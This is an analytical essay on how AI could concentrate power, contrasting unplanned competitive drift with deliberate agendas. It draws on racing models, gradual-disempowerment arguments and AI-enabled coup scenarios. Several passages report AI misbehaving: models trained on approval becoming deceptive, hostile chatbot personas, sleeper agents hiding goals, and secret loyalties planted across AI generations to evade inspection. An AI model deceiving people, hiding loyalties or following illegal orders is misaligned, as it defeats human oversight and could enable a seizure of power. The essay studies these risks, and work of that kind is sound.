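# Telling Competitive Drift from Deliberate Agendas in AI Risk Arguments

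## What separates competitive drift from a deliberate agenda?

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could leave most people without power rest on two kinds of cause. In competitive drift, many actors respond to competition and together produce an outcome that none of them aims for. A deliberate agenda is a plan by an identifiable actor or group to bring that outcome about. Both can lead to extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes the important decisions and nobody else can restrain it.

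Suppose that four firms come to control most of the world's AI labour, meaning the work that AI systems do in place of people. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, said such control might give a few companies millions of efficient AI workers that never stop, perhaps hundreds of millions. It would be as if those firms had grown a hundredfold while the rest stayed the same size.

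In one history of this world, the heads of the four firms planned to dominate the market. They divided it among themselves, bought up the supply of advanced chips so that nobody else could train a strong model, and lobbied for licences that only they could obtain. In another history, nobody planned this. Each firm bought chips because its rivals were buying them, customers moved to whichever system was cheapest and best, and smaller developers dropped out when they could not pay for the next round of training, until only four firms remained. An observer who looked only at market shares could not tell the two histories apart.

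The unplanned history does not need far-fetched assumptions. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of research on the problem, capital replaces labour once AI can do human work, and far fewer people own capital than have labour to sell. Control over AI labour therefore passes to the owners of capital, whichever of them wins the competition. This argument explains much of the concentration without a plot, but narrowing control to four firms would also take high entry costs or a runaway technical lead.

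Accounts of how competition produces results that nobody wants often use two terms. In a collective action problem, each actor does what is best for itself, given what the others do, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a race to the bottom as a situation in which competition drives actors to cut safety precautions, quality standards or oversight step by step to gain an advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how AI companies could cut their investment in responsible development until winning is barely worth it even for the winner. In the game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who lagged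 behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game with volunteers cannot show how AI companies behave, but this one does show that people take risks for reasons other than a taste for risk.

### Hadshar's question

Since the result looks the same either way, the difference must lie in what the actors were trying to do. Hadshar (2025), in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, asks whether it fits the facts to imagine "some actor consciously trying to bring power concentration about". If it does, she calls the process power-seeking. She calls it emergent if the system as a whole arrives at the result without any actor planning it. Power-seeking in this sense is a deliberate agenda, and competitive drift is the emergent case in which competition produces the result. Emergent concentration can also have other causes, such as technical change that moves faster than the election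 cycle.

Hadshar crossed this question with another, whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and drew a two-by-two. Typical scenarios for its four cells are these:

| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-seeking** | A small group uses AI to stage a coup | A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, takes over |
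| **Emergent** | The owners of AI grow rich and influential as other people's labour loses its value | Gradual disempowerment: AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state until human influence fades |

Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and expects most real scenarios to involve some planning and some drift. The scheme isn't her favourite, because it puts nearly all of AI risk into one category and its right-hand column doesn't separate power held by a few actors from power still spread among many, none of them human. One reader of her post added that the rows are not independent, because the same unplanned incentives that make governments less responsive to their people also make power grabs more likely.

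Another reader rejected the vertical axis. This reader argued that any system that survives has to predict its surroundings, and so has to minimise what theorists call free energy, roughly the gap between what a system expects and what happens to it. The essay *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* links this to power by equating gaining power over something with getting better at predicting how it will evolve. If power means control over the future, then everything that lasts seeks power, markets as much as military juntas. What Hadshar called emergent would then just be power-seeking by a slower actor, and the axis would measure time.

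Hadshar concedes that "emergent dynamics" is a woolly phrase, but she doesn't accept that the axis is time, and she gives two examples that she calls cartoons. In the first, a cabal of politicians follows a ten-year plan to turn their country into a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world. This is slow, but it belongs near the power-seeking end because it is planned. In the second, extremely persuasive AI systems happen to arrive before any defence against them. Competing actors fail to agree not to deploy them, and people lose their shared understanding of what is going on. This might take only a few months, but it belongs near the emergent end because nobody planned it. Hadshar grants that speed and intent often go together. She thinks violence and intent often do too, though the ten-year plan may need hardly any violence.

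The reader accepted the clarification and suggested "planned versus unplanned" as a better name. The free-energy argument may be right, but it does not affect the distinction. Even if everything that survives "seeks power", we still need to ask whether anyone had the outcome in mind. A firm that competes for customers seeks power in this broad sense without anyone there envisioning a world in which four firms control AI labour. The examples also show that the speed of a change is not evidence of whether it was planned.

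### Accidents, misuse and structure

An older division of AI risk makes the same distinction with prevention in mind. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticised the habit of sorting risks into accidents, in which an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which people use it unethically, most clearly out of malice. Both categories draw attention to the person at the last step before the harm, such as a careless engineer or malicious user, but the causal chain is often much longer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, which looks at the environment and incentives in which people build and use the technology. It assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide.

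One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped bring about a war that arose largely from defensive moves and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their part in the war, because the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

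Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

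The three-way split has lasted, though the wording has changed. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use four headings in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented these harms. They leave structural risks out of the paper on the grounds that the remedy often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly supply.

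A risk can have structural causes without being a case of drift, though. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, not as a category that excludes the others. For example, researchers under pressure to publish may spread a language model widely, and a propagandist may then use it to flood the internet with falsehoods. This harm involves both structural causes and a malicious actor. A deliberate agenda can also have structural causes, for instance when competition has already weakened the institutions that would have stopped it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would have to change to prevent the harm, while Hadshar asks what somebody was trying to do.

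In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that dividing AI risks into accident and misuse is harmful. "Accident" suggests an unpredictable event and excuses developers, but "a known side-effect is not an accident," as Krueger wrote in the discussion below the post. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. Krueger thinks that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

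Several readers made reasonable objections about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame, and that a driver who shuts his eyes for a dare and hits a shop has still had an accident. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded more as if no one in particular had done wrong. They never settled the usage. Byrnes did agree that the dichotomy works poorly for the most advanced AI, and gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries each order an AI system to kill in order to win a war, and together the systems wipe out humanity, which neither country ordered.

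### Three grades of intent

Lawyers have long had terms for the gap Krueger identified between wanting a result and being surprised by it. Ashton (2021) ranks them in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. The highest is direct intent, where the result is the actor's purpose. Next is oblique intent, which covers side effects. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. Killing the passengers is not his purpose, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Below that are recklessness, where the actor knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, and negligence, where the actor did not see the risk but should have.

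For arguments about AI and power, three grades are enough.

An actor aims at an outcome when the plan would fail without it. The four executives who plan to exclude everyone else from the market aim at control of AI labour. The bomber who wants the insurance money does not aim at the passengers' deaths, since he would be just as pleased if they all survived and he still got paid.

An actor foresees and accepts an outcome when it expects the outcome, or knows there is a serious chance of it, and goes ahead for other reasons. An example is an executive who has read the forecasts and believes that further automation will strip the public of its bargaining power, but expands anyway to keep up with a rival. This grade is broader than oblique intent, which requires near certainty, because it also includes recklessness. The Uber engineers probably belong here. A commenter on Whittlestone's post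 found it hard to believe that they had not realised the car would be less safe.

An outcome is unforeseen when nobody responsible saw it coming, whether or not they should have. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations may be prone to such outcomes. On its account, they can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice, through the same organisational habits that preceded earlier technological disasters.

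An outcome belongs to a deliberate agenda only if somebody aims at it. Other results of competition are competitive drift, even when people foresee them, because nobody's plan depends on them. Foreseen results have their own name, foreseen side effects, for two reasons. First, actors who did not see a danger may change course once someone shows it to them, while those who have already weighed it and gone ahead need a different incentive. Second, foresight is relevant to blame. Some philosophers distinguish intended harm from merely foreseen harm, such as the civilian deaths a pilot expects when bombing a military target. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, they do not hold that a lack of intention clears anyone of responsibility for harm they foresaw.

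There is a serious case for grouping foreseen outcomes with planned ones. English courts can convict of murder on oblique intent, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition of intent can allow unacceptable outcomes to be passed off as unintended side effects. That grouping might well be right if the purpose were to assign guilt. The purpose here is to explain what drives events, so it matters whether anyone would work to bring about the outcome if circumstances prevented it. Unlike an assassin, the insurance bomber would not go after the survivors.

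In law, people intend the means they choose, however good the end. In a 1960 English case, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Similarly, a company that seeks a monopoly over advanced AI because it believes only a monopoly can make AI safe has a deliberate agenda to gain that monopoly. People can also intend something they are unlikely to achieve. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss still intends to kill, and a group that plans to seize power has a deliberate agenda even if the plan is hopeless.

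These labels mean little without a named outcome. The same executive may aim for market leadership, foresee that smaller firms will close, and never have thought about what happens to elections when most voters no longer work. Two people can give opposite answers about whether the executive "intended this" and both be right, because they have different outcomes in mind.

They may also disagree because they judge the executive differently. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, indicate that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. An analyst who already thinks badly of an AI company will be inclined to treat side effects the company foresaw as its aims, and one who admires the company will be inclined to treat its aims as side effects.

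## How can competition disempower people when nobody intends it?

An analyst can study competitive drift without judging the people involved. For example, two labs, A and B, might be building the same kind of AI system. Each can be careful and test its system thoroughly before release, or careless and skip tests to finish sooner. If both are careful, each earns 3, in whatever unit the labs value. If both are careless, neither gets ahead and both release worse systems, so each earns 2. If only one is careless, it takes most of the market and earns 4, while the careful lab earns 1. The table gives lab A's earnings first.

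| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A is careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 4 instead of 3 by being careless, and if A expects B to be careless, A gets 2 instead of 1. A does better by being careless in either case. The same is true of B, so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing the head of either lab makes no difference if the new head wants the same things. This is the idea behind the substitution test, in which we ask whether a different actor in the same position would have done the same.

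In this game, carelessness wins whoever runs the labs, provided they care mostly about their own lab's success. Suppose instead that a new head counts each point the rival earns as 0.6 of a point of her own. If the rival is careful, care is now worth 4.8 to her and carelessness 4.6. If the rival is careless, care is worth 3.4 and carelessness 3.2. She chooses care in both cases, as would anyone who gave the rival's points more than half the weight of their own.

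Now suppose a regulator fines each careless lab 2. A careless lab facing a careful one keeps 2, less than the 3 it could earn through care. If both are careless, they keep nothing, and either could earn 1 by switching to care. Care is now the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both labs earn 3 and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would have this effect, but it has to apply to both labs. If only A faces it, A becomes careful while B stays careless and takes the market.

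### How the danger depends on the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which the number of teams and how much they dislike each other can vary. A game with two players and two choices cannot show the effects of changing either. Each of the *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

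A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so a weak team gains little from it when μ is large.

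Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since the AI works with probability *s* and a rival's success would have cost the team *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which happens at

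*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

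| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger falls as skill matters more and as enmity decreases. Surprisingly, it is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety too. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the setting, as the last row shows. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but under private information more teams can reduce it slightly if skill matters a lot, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

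No team in this model wants a disaster, or even prefers one to a rival's victory, since enmity never exceeds 1. Each team does know the risk it is taking, so a disaster would be a foreseen side effect. The percentages are not estimates for real AI companies, because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that all teams are equally hostile and that the race has a single finishing line. The model does show that the same people, with the same dislike of disaster, can act safely in one race and recklessly in another.

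### Adapting and being eliminated

In both models the competitors respond to the payoffs, but competition can change an industry even when nobody does. Suppose the lab head who stays careful because she values her rival's earnings faces a careless lab. She earns 1 in each round and the rival earns 4. If training the next model costs 2, her lab loses money every round until it closes, while the rival has 2 left over. The surviving lab is careless, but its head may just be careless by temperament and may never have thought about incentives.

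Competition works both by leading actors to adapt to incentives and by eliminating those who don't. Adaptation can be quick, but it requires people to see what is rewarded and to want the reward. Elimination doesn't require anyone to understand it, but it takes time, and the losers have to fail. A rich parent company or loyal customers can keep a careful lab in business for years. Putting principled people in charge can stop adaptation, but it can't stop elimination unless something also protects their organisations from the competitive disadvantage of acting on those principles.

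Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the essay on structural risk with Zwetsloot, used both engines in a 2015 theory of technological change. Scholars had long argued over technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics known as social constructivists studied particular inventions, such as the bicycle, and found that people with competing ideas had made real choices about their design. Dafoe's theory, military-economic adaptationism, explains how both sides could be right, since people make choices but economic and military competition limits which choices last.

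In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed with the old saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage by using a technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. He gave examples of large patterns that individual will does not explain. The most relevant here is the spread of agriculture, which happened even though the health and welfare of the median person probably declined. Another is the recovery of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the Second World War. The recovery is weaker evidence for the theory, since skills and institutions that survived the bombing could explain it even if competition contributed little.

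The theory depends mainly on scale. Within one organisation over a few years, people may have plenty of freedom, and the constructivists' account may fit better. Across many rival states over generations, choices that reduce wealth or military strength tend to disappear. The mechanism also requires that the technology gives a real advantage, that at least one group uses it, and that this group can pressure the rest. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that at critical moments much depends on the ideas and character of whoever is in the room, which was part of his reason for joining DeepMind. If the decisive period for AI lasts only a few years, competition may not have time to eliminate the choices that put a group at a disadvantage, and the theory would then support less fatalism about AI than about farming.

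### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) names processes that tend to play out regardless of who carries out the steps. An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than persuading one friend alone not to go.

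In the AI example, a story about a "production web", competing technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they need nothing from outside. They retire their remaining workers on generous pensions and stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow. Regulators no longer have a paper trail to follow. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, lawyers struggle to show that consumers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the firms are no longer serving them, the machinery is too well defended and too necessary to switch off, and it gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

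Critch then retells the story with different actors. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, while stricter countries either follow or lose influence. The outcome for people is the same each time. Critch explains this with a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. Competition rewards faster production and removes slower producers, so when one firm or country leaves a gap, another has an opportunity to fill it. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent with its own wishes.

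The disaster can be explained by the contributions of many actors or by pressure to produce that pushed humans out, and both explanations can be true. The second predicts that shutting down one company, or making one AI system safe, would only delay the result. The three stories don't test this prediction, because Critch decided how each would end, and governments fail in all of them. Critch also cites work showing that competition over standards has sometimes produced races to the top. Whether a real process is robust depends on how quickly rivals fill the gap when one actor drops out and whether any institution can restrain all of them at once.

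### Economy, culture and states

The production web is a story about firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. On this account, economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work instead, that need disappears. Deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike has little force when the employer can do without the strikers.

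In the American economy, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. People therefore do most of the producing and, by spending their wages, decide most of what gets produced. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that let AI make decisions to outcompete firms that keep humans checking every step. Employers and students who anticipate this will invest less in human skills, so AI will replace workers sooner. As wages shrink, people have less influence as customers, and production shifts towards whatever the remaining buyers want.

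People could lose influence in this way and still live well, perhaps on dividends or a basic income in a booming economy whose direction they no longer affect. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. Owning shares may not protect anyone for long. The English landed aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The argument therefore goes further than the claim that the owners of AI will grow rich, because the owners may lose control too.

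The argument about culture draws on evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed human hosts. Harmful ones often spread anyway, but the damage was limited because a community that followed a ruinous ideology tended to fail and take the ideology with it. AI systems can now write, recommend and increasingly "read" cultural material. Once they carry ideas without human help, an idea can survive even if it is terrible for people. AI can also test variations much faster than societies can learn to resist them. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

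States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. This dependence gave many rulers a reason to build schools and extend rights, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it helped move South Korea and Taiwan towards democracy. Depending on people also limits what rulers can do by force, because police and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that taxes AI profits and relies on automated surveillance and weapons needs much less from its population. The closest historical comparison Kulveit and colleagues give is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less answerable to its citizens. Competition with other countries pushes governments to rely on AI instead of citizens, even if they would prefer to keep humans in charge.

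Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these three systems to correct each other moves the problem from one to another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their wages, citizens who once funded the state depend on it for their income, which gives it more power over them just as they lose their influence over it. Asking the state to protect culture from AI gives officials more control over what people hear. Giving voters more direct power helps only if AI-made persuasion has not already shaped what they want. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which brings more favorable laws and further automation.

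Some of these steps are deliberate. The tobacco industry, one of their examples, worked for decades to influence both law and public attitudes. Tobacco companies were trying to sell cigarettes, and an AI company that fights a regulation is usually trying to protect its profits. Those are agendas, but the wider loss of human influence is still drift as long as nobody is working towards it.

The weakest point of the argument is its premise that AI will replace people in nearly every role. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If some indispensable work still requires people, those who do it keep some leverage. The oil comparison supports the direction of the argument but not its full extent, since oil has never replaced police officers or soldiers, and even rulers with oil money have to worry about revolt.

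Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the oil comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. Economists speak of a resource curse when a country with valuable minerals ends up with worse government or slower development, partly because its rulers can grow rich without a productive population. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to do the same on a larger scale. Once companies and governments get their income from AI rather than people's work, they lose their reason to invest in people. This can happen without anyone hating the public, because funding a school stops being the best use of the money. But the curse isn't automatic. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the revenue. On this reading, much depends on whether such institutions are in place before the AI income arrives.

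### What the early evidence can support

Nobody has observed the full process, so the available evidence concerns individual steps. One proposed step is that competition selects for harmful behaviour that no one requested. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small open language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, simulating an audience, chose between competing texts, and El and Zou trained the two models to produce more of what won. They then checked whether the texts had become less honest.

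In the headline results, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. A gain of 4.9 per cent in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent while disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, nearly tripling. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The results are good evidence that selecting for approval can produce deception that nobody intended. They are weaker evidence about competition, because a monopolist who trained a model to sell as much as possible might get the same result. Real audiences may also remember who lied to them, which a simulated audience making one-off choices can't do. The experiment also measured honesty rather than political or economic power.

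In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Claude models rated the conversations, and in a validation test over 95 per cent of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort reality, given to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

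About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had apparently done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and later regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret such a message don't tell the chatbot.

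Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its assistant on approval, or loses customers to a more flattering rival, therefore has an incentive to allow more such conversations, even if it doesn't want them. These conversations also became more common in feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers do not know why, and a change in who leaves feedback could explain it. They studied one company's product and did not test whether competition had shaped it. Someone can also take bad advice about a break-up without losing influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a possible link between these kinds of harm: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even when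 the teams' output reflects human values less well.

Work is another link, and drift there might look unremarkable from inside a firm. If AI led employers to hire fewer office workers, thousands of managers might each leave a post unfilled without deciding that the country should have fewer office workers.

A fall in the national number of office jobs would not by itself show that competition over AI was the cause, because higher interest rates or a correction after a burst of hiring can have the same effect. Researchers would need to know whether firms that adopted AI cut hiring more than similar firms that did not, and whether their rivals then followed. Even then, the fall in employment would establish only the first step of the argument, because people who lose bargaining power at work can still vote.

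### Would people let it happen?

The strongest recent criticism is sociological. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses a trend, and that they treat the public as onlookers. History suggests that people resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

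Jedlička expects conflict between groups whose income depends on AI and groups that lose by it, with results that vary by place. The European Union's tradition of social protection might soften the shock, and China's government could restrain deployment in ways the American government would not. People also react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. Fear of powerful AI could similarly change the course of AI development before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break in social development a "social singularity". The warning about gradual disempowerment may contribute to one. By October 2026, that warning had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

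This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt, and they say that it is still possible to intervene. They argue that these forms of resistance work because institutions depend on people, and that AI would remove that dependence. Hollywood writers could stop production because studios needed their scripts. A crowd can bring down a government when soldiers refuse to shoot, but automated weapons would make those soldiers unnecessary. Every uprising in Jedlička's history took place in a society that could not run without human beings, so these cases are little evidence about a society that could. Even the machine-breakers, as Jedlička acknowledges, often had only a short-lived effect. Competition makes resistance harder still, because a country that gives in to its protesters may fall behind one that doesn't.

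This reply works best for the end of the process. In the early years, companies still need staff, governments still need voters and soldiers, and people who see the danger can use that leverage to change the rules for everyone. The dispute is about whether people will organise before they stop being needed, which neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička has settled. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. But a revolt that comes after the police and the army have been automated would be much less likely to succeed than any in the past.

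## How could a small group use AI to take power on purpose?

Power depends on human cooperation, which makes revolts possible but also makes it hard to seize power from above. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to pass on orders and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plot. Suppose a plot needs 300 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With only ten people, the chance is about 90 per cent.

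Soldiers decide whether to support a coup partly by watching each other. In mature democracies they rarely attempt coups, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to democratic institutions. But soldiers who believe that a coup has already succeeded may see little point in resisting, so a plotter doesn't need the whole army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.

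Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let someone seize power with only a handful of helpers, or with none. They mean AI far more capable than the systems available when they wrote in April 2025. Such AI would outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and it could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that if each copy needed only as much computation as a human brain, one project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The argument would hold even if this estimate were a thousand times too high, because the equivalent of 5 million experts would still be far more than any plotter has ever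 had.

A small group might also gain control by becoming overwhelmingly rich or by damaging the public's understanding of events, but a coup is the clearest case of a deliberate agenda because nobody overthrows a government as a side effect of doing something else.

### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues worry about AI built to be loyal to whoever leads an institution, so that it would never refuse that leader's orders. They call this singular loyalty. A leader can want it without planning a coup. Managers like staff who follow instructions, and a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a request for military robots that obey the commander sounds reasonable.

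In one example, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during rising tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority. This ambiguity matters only when the head of state gives illegal orders, some of which the robots carry out.

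That gap is hard to close. A robot that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the courts and the president disagree. Commanders may not trust a machine with that judgement, and a robot that refuses too readily may be useless in battle. Existing military AI follows instructions and relies on human operators to keep its use lawful, which works only as long as there are human operators.

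An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Somebody has to create and hide a secret loyalty on purpose, whereas haste and vague drafting can produce an over-obedient robot. Finding a secret loyalty would therefore be much stronger evidence of a deliberate agenda than finding an over-obedient robot, although investigators would still have to work out what the person who created it meant to do with it.

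Davidson and colleagues think the leader of an AI project is the person most likely to try to take power, though officials, senior employees and foreign governments might too. While people still do the research, many of them would have to help or ignore what was happening. Once AI does the research, a leader could have each generation of systems make the next one secretly loyal, until one is used in weapons. An army that inspects that system carefully before buying it may still miss the secret loyalty, because the tampering began several generations earlier.

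The evidence for this danger is limited. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, so hidden aims are technically possible. But Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. Detection methods will also improve, but Davidson and colleagues worry that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to the system's inner workings and training data.

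A plotter could also benefit from AI that no army has deployed, if few others have anything as good. If everyone had equally capable systems, rivals could use them to spot and resist a plot. Davidson and colleagues expect access to the most capable systems to narrow because training costs are rising, because the first project to automate its own research might pull far ahead, and because governments might merge several projects into one.

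A few companies already control most of the supply of AI hardware. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. These companies could cut others off, but they don't necessarily control the AI that runs on their hardware, since cloud companies rent much of their capacity to customers.

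Access to AI can narrow within an organisation too. A company has good reasons to keep advanced hacking abilities from the public and most of its employees. But its chief executive may claim an exemption, and employees whose jobs AI has taken over no longer need access. A sensible security rule could then leave one or two people with unrestricted use of the strongest AI in the world.

### From a research project to the White House

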